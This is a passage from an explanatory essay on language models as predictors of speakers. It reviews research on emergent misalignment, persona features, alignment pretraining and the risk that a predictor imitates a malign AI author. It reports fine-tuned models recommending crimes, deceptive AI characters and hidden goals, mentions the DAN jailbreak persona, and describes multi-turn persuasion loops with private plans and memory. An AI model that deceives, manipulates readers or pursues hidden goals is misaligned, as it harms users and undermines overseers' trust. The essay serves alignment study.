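Real networks only approximate such a mixture, partly because their memory is limited. Suppose that the model in the example with letters can read only its last ten letters, and that the deceiver writes only B's after his first B. After ten A's, the deceiver has a weight of 1/1025, and further A's can't reduce it because older ones drop out of view. Each new letter then has a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a B, so one eventually appears and the model never returns to the honest speaker. Commenters took this as a partial rescue of Nardo's conjecture, but the result depends heavily on the length of the memory. With a memory of 100 letters, the average wait for a B would be more than $10^{30}$ letters. A network could also make errors that favor the honest speaker, and the mathematics doesn't determine which kind of error is more common.

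Users break the balance when they choose among outputs. Suppose someone has the model write 20 forum posts and keeps one that contains "trust me" if any do, perhaps simply because they like a confident tone. There is a 43% chance that at least one post contains the phrase, and the manipulator's average weight in the kept post is about 21%, double what it was. Many programs also break the balance by favoring likely tokens more strongly than the model's probabilities do.

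Further training can directly change how much weight a model gives each speaker. Nardo argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly, cannot remove a deceiver who behaves well while people are rating him. That is right, but another commenter replied that a deceiver who survives the training need not gain weight from it. If honest speakers have 90% of the weight, open cheats 8% and careful deceivers 2%, removing every cheat raises the careful deceivers only to 2.2%. To gain more than that, they would have to do better than honest speakers at whatever the training rewards.

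### Training on insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can change its conduct much more widely. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with a reply that had a security flaw. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

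In their persona selection account, Marks and colleagues treat a chatbot as a character that the network predicts. To work out how a training example will change that character, they suggest asking what sort of person would give that reply to that request. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's code may be malicious, so training on such examples should make the chatbot more like a malicious person. Someone who writes flawed code for a security class is just doing what the teacher asked. Developers already use this idea in a technique called inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for the bad behavior to the training examples so that the reply no longer suggests malice.

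In its strongest form, the account says that fine-tuning works like conditioning. Each training example, a request $x_i$ with a reply $y_i$, reweights the speakers as a prompt would:

$$P(s \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(s) \times \prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, s)$$

Taken literally, this account predicts a much larger effect than the one observed. If a saboteur were just 1% more likely than a careless programmer to write each flawed reply, 6,000 examples would multiply the odds of a saboteur by about $10^{26}$, and the model should behave like one nearly all the time, but most of its answers were harmless. Perhaps most of the probability went to speakers who write bad code for innocent reasons, or perhaps fine-tuning only loosely resembles Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues consider the strongest form of the account somewhat too strong for the evidence.

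At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice gave a list that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

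GPT-4o had written the wrong answers on instructions to be wrong, so they may have carried a villain's style that the model learned to imitate. Wang and colleagues therefore tried reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A grader rewarded wrong answers and gave no examples to copy. The model still became misaligned in many of the subjects, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or DAN, a rule-breaking character users invented to get around ChatGPT's restrictions. A single score carries much less information than a written answer, so the details of these characters must have come mostly from what the model already knew.

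The change was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar number of good health answers reduced it to 0.5%. This is easier to explain if the original fine-tuning mainly changed which character the model produced than if it rebuilt the model's values. But small changes of many kinds are easy to undo, so the reversal only modestly supports speaker selection.

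Nadaf failed to reproduce the control with the security course. In experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller model, copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. Copies trained on the same code with an educational framing did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the opposite of the expected result. The first step of training shifted the model's probabilities toward misaligned answers more for the insecure version, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift that both versions shared. Benign chat data caused a larger shift in the same direction than insecure code did. At least in this model, the apparent intent behind the examples made a small difference at the start of training and no visible difference in the expected direction by the end.

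### Finding characters inside the network

If fine-tuning selects a character that the network already had, the network should contain traces of that character beforehand. Wang and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal states into many separate features. They trained it on GPT-4o's pretraining data, then looked for features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. In ordinary documents, the feature that affected misalignment most strongly responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned copies made them behave better. The feature was also more active in every misaligned copy they examined than in any aligned one.

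Several of the other strongest features were related to sarcasm. Copies trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. Copies trained on subtly wrong advice instead activated a feature for understatement. The fine-tuned models therefore seem to imitate different mixes of unpleasant characters rather than a single villain. Some of those characters are joking, but a reader who takes a sarcastic remark about medicine seriously could still be harmed.

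Persona vectors are a simpler tool for the same job. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the method, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers start from a description of a trait, such as "evil". They then do what Karvonen did with strong and weak chess players, and subtract one average internal state $\bar{h}$ from another:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

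Adding a multiple of $v$ strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that prompts and fine-tuning both shift the model along the same vectors, as one would expect if fine-tuning acts somewhat like a prompt. The "evil" vector broke down into smaller features, including psychological manipulation and insults, that activate on examples of such behavior in pretraining text.

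Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the text behind such features. In four models with public weights, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Among a million web documents, the ones that best matched these features were often stories about villains and domination. This is the most direct evidence so far that the bad characters come from human writing, although a document that activates a feature did not necessarily create it.

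Nadaf tested whether a model needs such a structure to become misaligned by having the Qwen model read the same reply twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as the words of a cautious one. Because the words were identical, the difference between the model's internal states shows what it represents about the speaker. The directions of these differences overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed these directions from the internal state throughout a harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random set of directions of the same size changed nothing. Adding the extracted directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the removal may have blocked the fine-tuning's effects entirely rather than kept them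 narrow. Nadaf also extracted the directions from a model that already had assistant training, so it remains unclear whether pretraining alone creates them.

### Stories about misbehaving AI

A chatbot's prompt usually identifies the speaker as an AI, and human writing contains many fictional AIs that lie and seize power. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. A machine that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example in discussions of AI danger, and they find it very implausible that anything in the model's later training encouraged this goal. In a 2023 experiment that they cite, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German,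 although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI has this effect on a larger scale. They trained four networks of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the data, in which AIs faced difficult choices. The AIs chose badly in one network's documents and well in the other's. They then asked each network, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The invented documents covered the first group of scenarios below, but not the second.

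| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The results for good examples are impressive, particularly on new scenarios. Bad examples raised misaligned choices by only six points on scenarios effectively covered in the network's training text, and not at all on new ones. Every question had two options, so guessing would score 50%, and a score of 51% doesn't show a consistent tendency toward misaligned choices. Filtering gives better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, although a network trained on little text about AI may also just interpret the questions differently.

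Tice and colleagues then gave all four networks the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the network trained on the good stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The network trained on the bad stories also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. This reversal is hard to explain if bad stories simply make bad characters more likely. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target that behavior. They also tried their method against emergent misalignment, but it did not work. Because each network was expensive to train, they did not repeat the runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

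### Changed speakers, changed values or damaged characters

The most direct challenge to the persona account is *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, then had another model rate how evil the answers to 822 prompts were. Before the fine-tuning, they had measured how far each prompt lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal state. Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers, and the rank correlation between distance and evil rating averaged −0.73. They averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, so single prompts are probably harder to predict. When they instead made a model evil with an instruction in the prompt, distance made no difference. They conclude that fine-tuning does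 something fundamentally different from switching to an evil persona.

Format also affected misalignment, which fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues rewrote conversations as computer functions and insecure code as conversations, keeping the content the same. They did not find one direction for misalignment that works in every model. In Olmo, an openly documented model, the direction from bad medical advice was similar to the one from bad financial advice (0.77 on average, where 1 means the same direction) but unrelated to the one from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the copy trained on bad medical advice made that copy more misaligned.

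These results are strong evidence against the idea that a single malicious speaker takes over every conversation. They are weaker evidence against the mixture formula, because its weights depend on the prompt. A model could learn to give bad advisers more weight when a prompt asks for advice, without changing how it translates. Distance in the model's internal state may also partly reflect who seems to be speaking, not only the topic. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that misalignment is broad but uneven, and that the internal states of both the base model and the assistant, before the harmful training, partly predict which questions it will affect. Still, a speaker account that allows a different shift for every kind of prompt can explain almost any result after the fact, whereas the distance measure can be used to predict results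 in advance.

Training on harmful data might also damage the characters themselves. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that when models trained this way answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers were less consistent when the same role was repeated. In Qwen3-235B, the internal differences between characters also occupied fewer dimensions than in the original model or in a copy with harmless training. In the formula, selection changes the weights $P(s \mid \text{prompt})$, while this damage changes what each speaker would say. Both could happen at once, and a test that only counts evil answers can't separate them.

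A general shift in values would affect the text whoever was speaking. Marks and colleagues report a test that bears on this, although it concerns ordinary assistant training instead of harmful fine-tuning. A user says he will flip a coin to decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid, and the model predicts the result as part of the *user's* message. In one version, where heads meant the preferred task, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability. The result of a coin flip doesn't depend on the assistant's preferences, so the assistant's training had affected more than the assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues think that the assistant's traits may leak into other characters, or that the network may have acquired preferences of its own, but they do not claim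 to know which.

A model may deceive a user without producing a character who lies. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who doesn't know who won, whenever the Olympics come up. The user gets the same false impression either way, but searching the network for a lying character would find one only in the first case.

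## What the research on conditioning predictive models warns of

Asking a predictive model for good work can change which author it predicts, because some authors are more likely than others to produce good work. Hubinger and colleagues built much of their 2023 paper around this effect. They hoped to get AI safety research from a powerful predictor by giving it the opening of a research document and letting it predict the rest. Their main fear was that if the document had to be good enough, its most likely author would be a dangerous AI.

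### Predicting what a camera would record

The paper assumes a model that has learned how the world produces its training data, from the events themselves to the people who write about them and the programs that collect their writing. The paper's comparison of training data to a camera's output covers this whole process. Given a prompt, such a model would infer which states of the world most likely led to that text. For example, if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. The model would then predict what else the camera would record.

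Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a capable model could simulate only an author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect the model to represent the author's immediate surroundings in detail and distant events only roughly. On this view, the model responds to a prompt by predicting the world the text came from as well as its author. For an article dated 2050, that world may well contain powerful AIs, one of which might have written the article.

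The user controls the model by choosing the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment is the task of making AI systems do what people intend). The model wrote that no single solution existed, which is probably what an article with that title would say. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to a research group that works on alignment, the model wrote an introduction that claimed to present a full solution. They point out that this document only claims to solve the problem, and they couldn't tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

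*Conditioning Predictive Models* favors using a predictor to predict people doing difficult work in a world without advanced AI. It also warns of self-fulfilling predictions and of models that treat their data as the product of a simulation, but most of its remedies concern who the predicted author is.

### Why exceptional text suggests an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. The same reasoning applies to essays and research papers once AIs can write them better than people.

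Suppose that AIs are 1% of authors, and that a text of the required quality comes from a human once in 100,000 tries and from an AI once in 100. (These numbers are invented.) Out of ten million texts, AIs write 100,000, of which 1,000 are good enough. Humans write the other 9.9 million, of which 99 are good enough. The author of a good enough text is therefore an AI with a probability of 1,000/1,099, or about 91%. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

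$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{human} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{AI})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{human})} = \frac{1}{99} \times 1{,}000 \approx 10.1$$

The first factor depends on how common AI authors are, and the second on how much more often they reach the required quality. Hubinger and colleagues expected both to grow as AIs wrote more of the web and became better writers. The table shows how the result changes with each factor, again with invented numbers.

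| Required quality | Human success rate | AI success rate | Chance of an AI author if AIs write 1% of texts | Chance if AIs write 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1% | 30% |
| Good | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 5% | 68% |
| Exceptional | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.8% |

Hubinger and colleagues found weak evidence in GPT-3.5 that models infer AI authorship from the quality of a text. When asked to continue an article called "The future of AI", the model produced several bland paragraphs and then added that an AI writer had written them. When they asked for the author at the top of the article instead, the model answered "Sophia". It may have inferred an AI author from its own bland prose, but they note that a line about authorship may appear at the end of an article mostly when the author is an AI. The model also had some assistant training, which could have made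 it more likely to call itself an AI.

An AI author may be harmless. If 5% of the AI authors in the example were malign, a malign AI would write 0.05% of ordinary texts and about 4.5% of exceptional ones. Hubinger and colleagues imagine such an AI publishing safety research designed to mislead anyone who obtained it from a predictor. The predictor could be harmful without being superintelligent, since it would be unwise to trust even a human researcher who was trying hard to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Its training data would not have to contain a malign AI either, because the predictor only needs to represent the possibility that one exists. For most of the paper, they assume that reading such a prediction is always fatal, which is very cautious, especially for a predictor that imitates the superintelligence badly.

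*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that predicting the future is fairly safe if malign AIs are unlikely to exist in it, but dangerous otherwise. Without some remedy, conditioning a predictor would therefore succeed only in worlds that were going to be safe anyway.

### Making a human author more likely

A prompt can try to avoid AI authors by asking for text from the next few months, before anyone is likely to build a powerful AI. But people are also less likely to produce an exceptional result in a few months than in ten years, so the shorter period may raise the probability that an AI wrote it.

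A prompt can also be set in the past, but Hubinger and colleagues see problems with both ways of doing this. Developers could train the model only on old text, but that wastes much of the available data and limits what users can ask. Or they could train it on everything and then write a prompt describing a past that never happened, such as a nuclear war in 2020. Text from 2022 contains plenty of evidence that there was no such war, so a model trained on it may continue the prompt as fiction, or as a record that some AI has tampered with.

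Models do respond to cues about when a text was written. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a post skeptical of relying on personas to make superintelligence safe, mentions a model that began to answer in Victorian prose after fine-tuning on archaic bird names. However, a Victorian style doesn't show that the model has stopped using what it learned about later times. GPT-3.5 also had difficulty with future dates. It tended to use "today" for the present even in texts it was supposed to write from the future, and it often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 inauthentic. Hubinger and colleagues weakly believed that it treated text about the future as fiction.

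Another remedy is to describe a world in which something has stopped AI development. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests a disaster that destroys chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, or a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to keep working for a long time. But the prompt can only supply reports of these events, and a malign superintelligence that already existed in secret could have faked them. A good predictor has to give that possibility some probability.

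As an invented example, suppose the model gives such a hidden superintelligence a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that it would fake whatever the prompt describes. If a real war has a probability of 1 in 100, reports of one raise the probability of the superintelligence to about 1%. If the prompt also describes a breakthrough that researchers would make in only 1 in 500 of the worlds with a real war, the probability rises to about 83%. Each unlikely detail the user adds to keep AIs out also makes a malign AI a better explanation of the whole prompt. These figures depend heavily on the assumption about faking. If the superintelligence faked this particular story only one time in 1,000, the 83% would fall to 0.5%. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that malign AIs could not really anticipate and fake every prompt exactly, which works in the user's favor.

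Specifying a trusted human author seems more direct. If developers marked every training document with its web address and date, a user could ask for a page from a reliable site rather than one that merely mentions it. The prompt could also include signed endorsements from experts. But addresses and endorsements are also observations, which someone could have faked or mislabeled.

Developers could instead remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model would learn never to predict any. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this would work. Any AI text that slipped through would undermine that training, and nobody knows how to control what a model learns about the way developers collect its data. Perhaps most seriously, a malign AI could manipulate people into writing what it wants, so human-written text could still serve the AI's purpose. Tice and colleagues filtered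 out discussion of AI rather than text written by AI, so their experiment does not test this remedy.

A filter for AI-written text that checks documents one at a time could also fail if many acceptable documents together described the same AI. Qureshi, in a summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes a similar effect in fine-tuning, where models can combine training examples that are each harmless and infer a much broader character from them.

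The remaining main remedy is to ask the model for less. Asking for more than it can do raises the probability of an AI author without improving the text, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying a series of less and less likely prompts and stopping when the results no longer improve. With a modest request, the model might predict the work of a single researcher who is always in a good mood and well rested. The most they consider reasonable to request is what a group of very capable people could achieve in about five years under perfect conditions. If no conceivable group of humans could write the text, no prompt can make a human author likely. They therefore don't claim that conditioning will work for arbitrarily capable models. They hope that research from the first powerful models will help make the next ones safe.

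Even if careful users limit what they request, a careless user can still make a dangerous request. In the paper's example, someone on the team that built the model uses it to look up stock prices for the year they retire, or to predict their great-grandchildren out of curiosity. Either request could lead the model to predict a manipulative future AI.

Hubinger and colleagues also considered splitting a problem among many short predictions, each too modest to suggest an AI author. If each prediction has an independent 1% chance of coming from a malign AI, there is a 63% chance that at least one in 100 does. The total risk stays at 1% if the model's predictions all have the same kind of author, human or malign AI, and only the user is unsure which. Feeding one prediction into the next prompt can still suggest an AI author, because a world where years of research appear overnight probably contains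 a powerful AI.

They also doubted the other remedies. Conditioning on a world where AIs are well aligned requires a good idea of how to align them. Asking the model how to condition it safely requires some reason to trust whoever's answer it predicts. Accepting only proofs that a computer can check would exclude nearly everything users want, and even a valid proof might put its reader at risk.

### How safe the human authors are

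Hubinger and colleagues expect text written only by humans, even unusual ones, to be "fairly safe", but they are writing about existential risk, meaning catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. A con artist who talks one patient out of a necessary medicine does far less harm than that. The remedies they propose would not exclude him either, because a prompt that specifies 1990, no advanced AI and a genuine human author can still select a swindler.

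A predictor of humans may also be more dangerous than the humans it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues mention weapon designs and viruses that malicious users could extract from predicted human research. Training also penalizes a model heavily for giving low probability to something a person wrote, but only indirectly for giving some probability to things that nobody would write. A base model therefore sometimes produces text that no human would, and the case for trusting human authors does not cover that text. A predicted person, such as a simulated Bill Gates whose interviews a company uses to make decisions, might also work out that he is being simulated. Hubinger and colleagues do not predict how he would react.

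The case for preferring a human author to a present-day AI has weakened for text that both are able to write. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considered whether he would rather rely on what Claude 3 Opus, a model released in 2024, would want after long reflection, or on what an average human would want. He called it close and said he would probably pick Claude. This does not contradict the 2023 warning about superintelligences, because he remains very worried about future AIs.

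### The most convincing case and the most successful adviser

The calculation about AI authors works equally well for any two groups that differ in how often they reach the required standard. Suppose that someone asks a predictor for the most convincing case that a medicine is safe. Let 90% of authors argue only what they think the evidence supports, while 10% write whatever works. If 1 in 1,000 texts by the careful authors is convincing enough, and 1 in 50 by the unscrupulous ones, then the author is unscrupulous with a probability of

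$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.02}{0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.9 \times 0.001} \approx 69\%$$

The figures are invented, but such a gap is plausible when the evidence is mixed, because careful authors have to mention the bad trials. The gap may disappear when the evidence for the medicine is overwhelming, because there is little to gain by misrepresenting it.

Asking for a successful adviser has a similar effect. Let $A$ be an adviser's accuracy and $P$ his persuasiveness, each in standard deviations above the average, and suppose that success depends on $A + 3P$, because clients can judge how an adviser sounds more easily than whether he is right. If the two traits are unrelated and follow normal distributions, advisers three standard deviations above the average in success are, on average, about 2.8 above it in persuasiveness but only 0.9 above it in accuracy. If persuasive advisers tend to be less accurate,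 with a correlation of $\rho$ between the traits, the covariance of accuracy with success is $1 + 3\rho$, which is negative when $\rho$ is below −1/3. In that case, the most successful advisers tend to be less accurate than average.

Prompting a predictive model for an accurate adviser helps only if outward signs indicate accuracy, because the prompt can describe only signs such as the adviser's reputation, testimonials and number of clients. A weather forecaster with a good reputation is probably accurate, since everyone soon sees whether it rained. Reputation is much weaker evidence for someone who recommends medicines that take twenty years to do harm.

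Training on human ratings can make the same selection without anyone writing a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues imagine rewarding a model for images that people find beautiful. The model might learn to predict a more beautiful world or a flatterer who wants the rater's approval, and we couldn't tell which from the reward alone. They suggest limiting the size of the reward so that it can move the model only so far from its original predictions.

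They also propose using a model to test many arguments and find the ones most likely to persuade other people to slow down AI development, which raises this problem directly. They add that users should first make sure their claims are true, because the model might help them argue convincingly for something false. That is sensible advice for users who can check the claims independently, but a patient who asks whether a medicine is safe usually doesn't already know the answer.

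### Whether trained models still predict

All of these remedies assume that the model is a predictor, which may not remain true after reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues considered it plausible but uncertain that training on human ratings just conditions the original predictor in a complicated way, which they called the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis." The alternative is that training produces an agent with its own goal. Changing whom the prompt describes would not stop such an agent from pursuing that goal.

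They cite a result by Korbak and Perez that supports the hypothesis in an idealized case. If training rewards good answers and also penalizes the model for moving away from its original probabilities, the best possible result is

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto P_{\text{old}}(x) \times e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for text $x$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reward playing the part of evidence. If $\beta$ is 1, a text with a reward 2 points higher than another gains a factor of about 7.4 in relative probability. Actual training only approximates this, and trained models often settle on a few high-scoring answers when the formula would preserve more variety.

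Hudson, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, defended the approach in *The case for predictive models* (2024), but acknowledged that the ideas had largely failed to gain support and that even the people who wrote the paper had mostly moved on to other work. Hudson also acknowledged that existing language models might be collections of heuristics rather than predictors with a causal understanding of the world, but argued that more dangerous models would need such an understanding. A model that predicts the real world well may also be unable to predict hypothetical worlds without extra training, which is a serious practical obstacle because most of the remedies describe hypothetical worlds.

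One commenter called the safety proposal extremely dubious. If a model could already speed up safety research tenfold with ordinary training, but careful conditioning needed a much larger model to do the same, then waiting for the larger model would mean building the more dangerous one. Hudson mostly agreed about current models, but expected developers to build the larger ones anyway. Another commenter still regarded a predictor that predicts a deceptive AI as a huge problem. These positions are compatible, because the warning about predictors can be correct even if the plan for using them is bad.

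By late 2025, Hubinger had become more confident that predictive training alone produces predictors, because models had remained predictors as they grew. He lowered his estimate of the chance that scaling up pretraining would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% at the start of 2024 to 1–5%. He was more concerned about reinforcement learning, and applied the 2023 argument about authors to it. A weak model plays a superintelligent AI badly, so training that rewards success will favor other characters. As the model improves, its superintelligent characters start to do better than the ones based on fiction, and training selects them instead. Some of those characters may be malign and good at hiding it. This can happen even if no user asks for exceptional text, because the training itself rewards it.

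Hubinger worried most about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because it might produce a coherent agent instead of selecting an existing character. He thought developers had done little of this so far. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a summary of the account by Marks and colleagues, also raises the possibility that heavier training will make models less like personas, and notes that such training grew substantially in 2025. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues expects large amounts of reinforcement learning to distort the existing persona rather than switch to a new one. Qureshi, however, reports Evans's current guess that most sophisticated agency in models operates through personas. If Evans is right, it still matters which author a model predicts, although the prompt may influence this less than training does.

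AIs also write far more of the web now than when the 2023 paper appeared. This makes an AI author more likely even for ordinary requests, as the table's last column shows, and makes it harder to collect recent text written only by humans. The likelihood of a *malign* author rises less, because most of the new text comes from chatbots and Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned. The AI author that a prompt selects today is therefore probably an ordinary assistant. It is also uncertain how much models use information about authorship, since the base models in Laubrock's experiments could not identify which texts were by AIs.

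## When predicted manipulation reaches a real reader

A prediction harms nobody while it stays inside the network, whichever author the model predicts. A network *represents* a manipulator when its internal state carries information about someone who wants to mislead a reader. It *prints* a manipulator's words when a program turns its predictions into text. A system *pursues* a manipulator's goal when its outputs keep changing in ways that bring the goal closer, as when a salesman answers a patient's doubts one after another until the patient buys the medicine. A spam filter that has learned what swindlers want only represents them. A program that writes a villain's letter for a novel also prints his words, but it stops at the end of the letter, and both the villain and his victim are fictional.

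### From a prediction to a campaign

The network outputs a list of probabilities, and a manipulative speaker with a weight of 1% accounts for 1% of it. Readers see replies sampled from those probabilities. Out of a million replies, about 10,000 will be the manipulator's, and the readers of those replies get the manipulation undiluted.

Feeding the output back lets the manipulation adapt. A chat program puts the patient's answer into the next prompt, together with everything before it. If he writes that he is afraid of needles, the model predicts what a salesman would write to someone who is afraid of needles. The network need not store a goal between messages, because the conversation itself records how far the sale has got. Suppose that each message persuades an undecided patient one time in ten. A leaflet gets a single attempt, but a series of ten messages succeeds with a probability of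 $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. (The numbers are invented, and 65% is too high if some patients would never buy.)

A long swindle also needs a plan, and a network that only predicts may not have one. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one. A chatbot gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and if the user makes it generate the final answer again, it will sometimes name a different object. Similarly, a simulated swindler may hint at a plan without having one. The paper adds that this is easy to fix by having the program write the object down where the user can't see it. A private note such as "earn his trust first, mention the price on Friday" would likewise affect every later prediction, and a memory file that lasts between conversations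 would let the plan run for weeks. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer already have a place for such notes.

Tools such as an email account let a model's predicted words have effects before anyone checks them. The words can also have effects through a reader who takes them as advice. A patient who stops his treatment because of them does something the model could not have done itself. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call the actions available to a system its *affordances*. They count affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness as the three ingredients of agency, and expect that removing any one would make a system much less risky.

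### Whose goal it is

*Simulators* (Janus, 2022) gives the best-known account of how a predictor relates to its characters. On this account, if training has really made a model such as GPT a predictor, the model is a simulator, which can produce characters with goals as well as things that have none. Similarly, the laws of physics apply to both a thief and a falling rock, and nobody would attribute the thief's goal to the laws.

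Shanahan and colleagues, who focus on base models, describe chatbots as playing roles and deny that the underlying simulator has any agency, beliefs or goals of its own. When users provoke a chatbot into making threats, they are seeing one of the many characters that its training text supports, not the model's true self. They apply the same reasoning to false statements. A chatbot whose training data stop before the 2022 football World Cup may claim that France are the champions. A person who said this would be sincerely mistaken, but the chatbot is playing an assistant who is well informed as of 2018. It can't literally deceive anyone on purpose either, although it can play a character who does.

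Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero agree about the predictor but are less reassured. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. By this definition, a model trained to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed with respect to that text. They add that developers can easily make it goal-directed through instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or the software they build around it. Even plain sampling often produces goal-directed behavior, especially when the prompt sets a goal, because the model imitates text by people who have goals.

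These positions conflict less than they seem to because they describe different systems. Janus, like Shanahan and colleagues, describes the network, or the network plus sampling. A product that talks to patients also includes a prompt, a loop, perhaps a memory, and the patients' replies. This larger system can pursue a sale even if none of its parts has that goal.

### Whether it matters that the agency is real

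Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one looks "a little moot" once role play affects the world, whether through the user or tools such as email. They are plainly right in the case of the patient who gives up a necessary medicine.

The difference still matters to anyone who has to predict what the system will do next, or stop it. A predicted swindler gives up where swindlers usually do, makes the same mistakes, and disappears when the prompt describes someone else. A system with its own goal would keep pursuing it under a new prompt and might find methods that no swindler has tried. Developers who find a manipulative message therefore need to know which kind of system they have before choosing a remedy. The coin-flip test that Marks and colleagues report is relevant because a preference that also affects the user's lines is hard to attribute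 to the assistant character alone.

The reply also doesn't show that a model's manipulative text does much harm. That depends on how much the text changes what people believe and do.

### How far a model's words move people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue. A model simply told to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points on average, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

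A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message that GPT-4o had written. This fits the idea that feedback from the reader makes manipulation more effective, though conversations also contain more words. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained.

The same experiments separated several possible sources of persuasiveness. In the table, both columns give changes in percentage points.

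| Change to the model | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more pretraining compute, with the same chat training | +1.8 | higher |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
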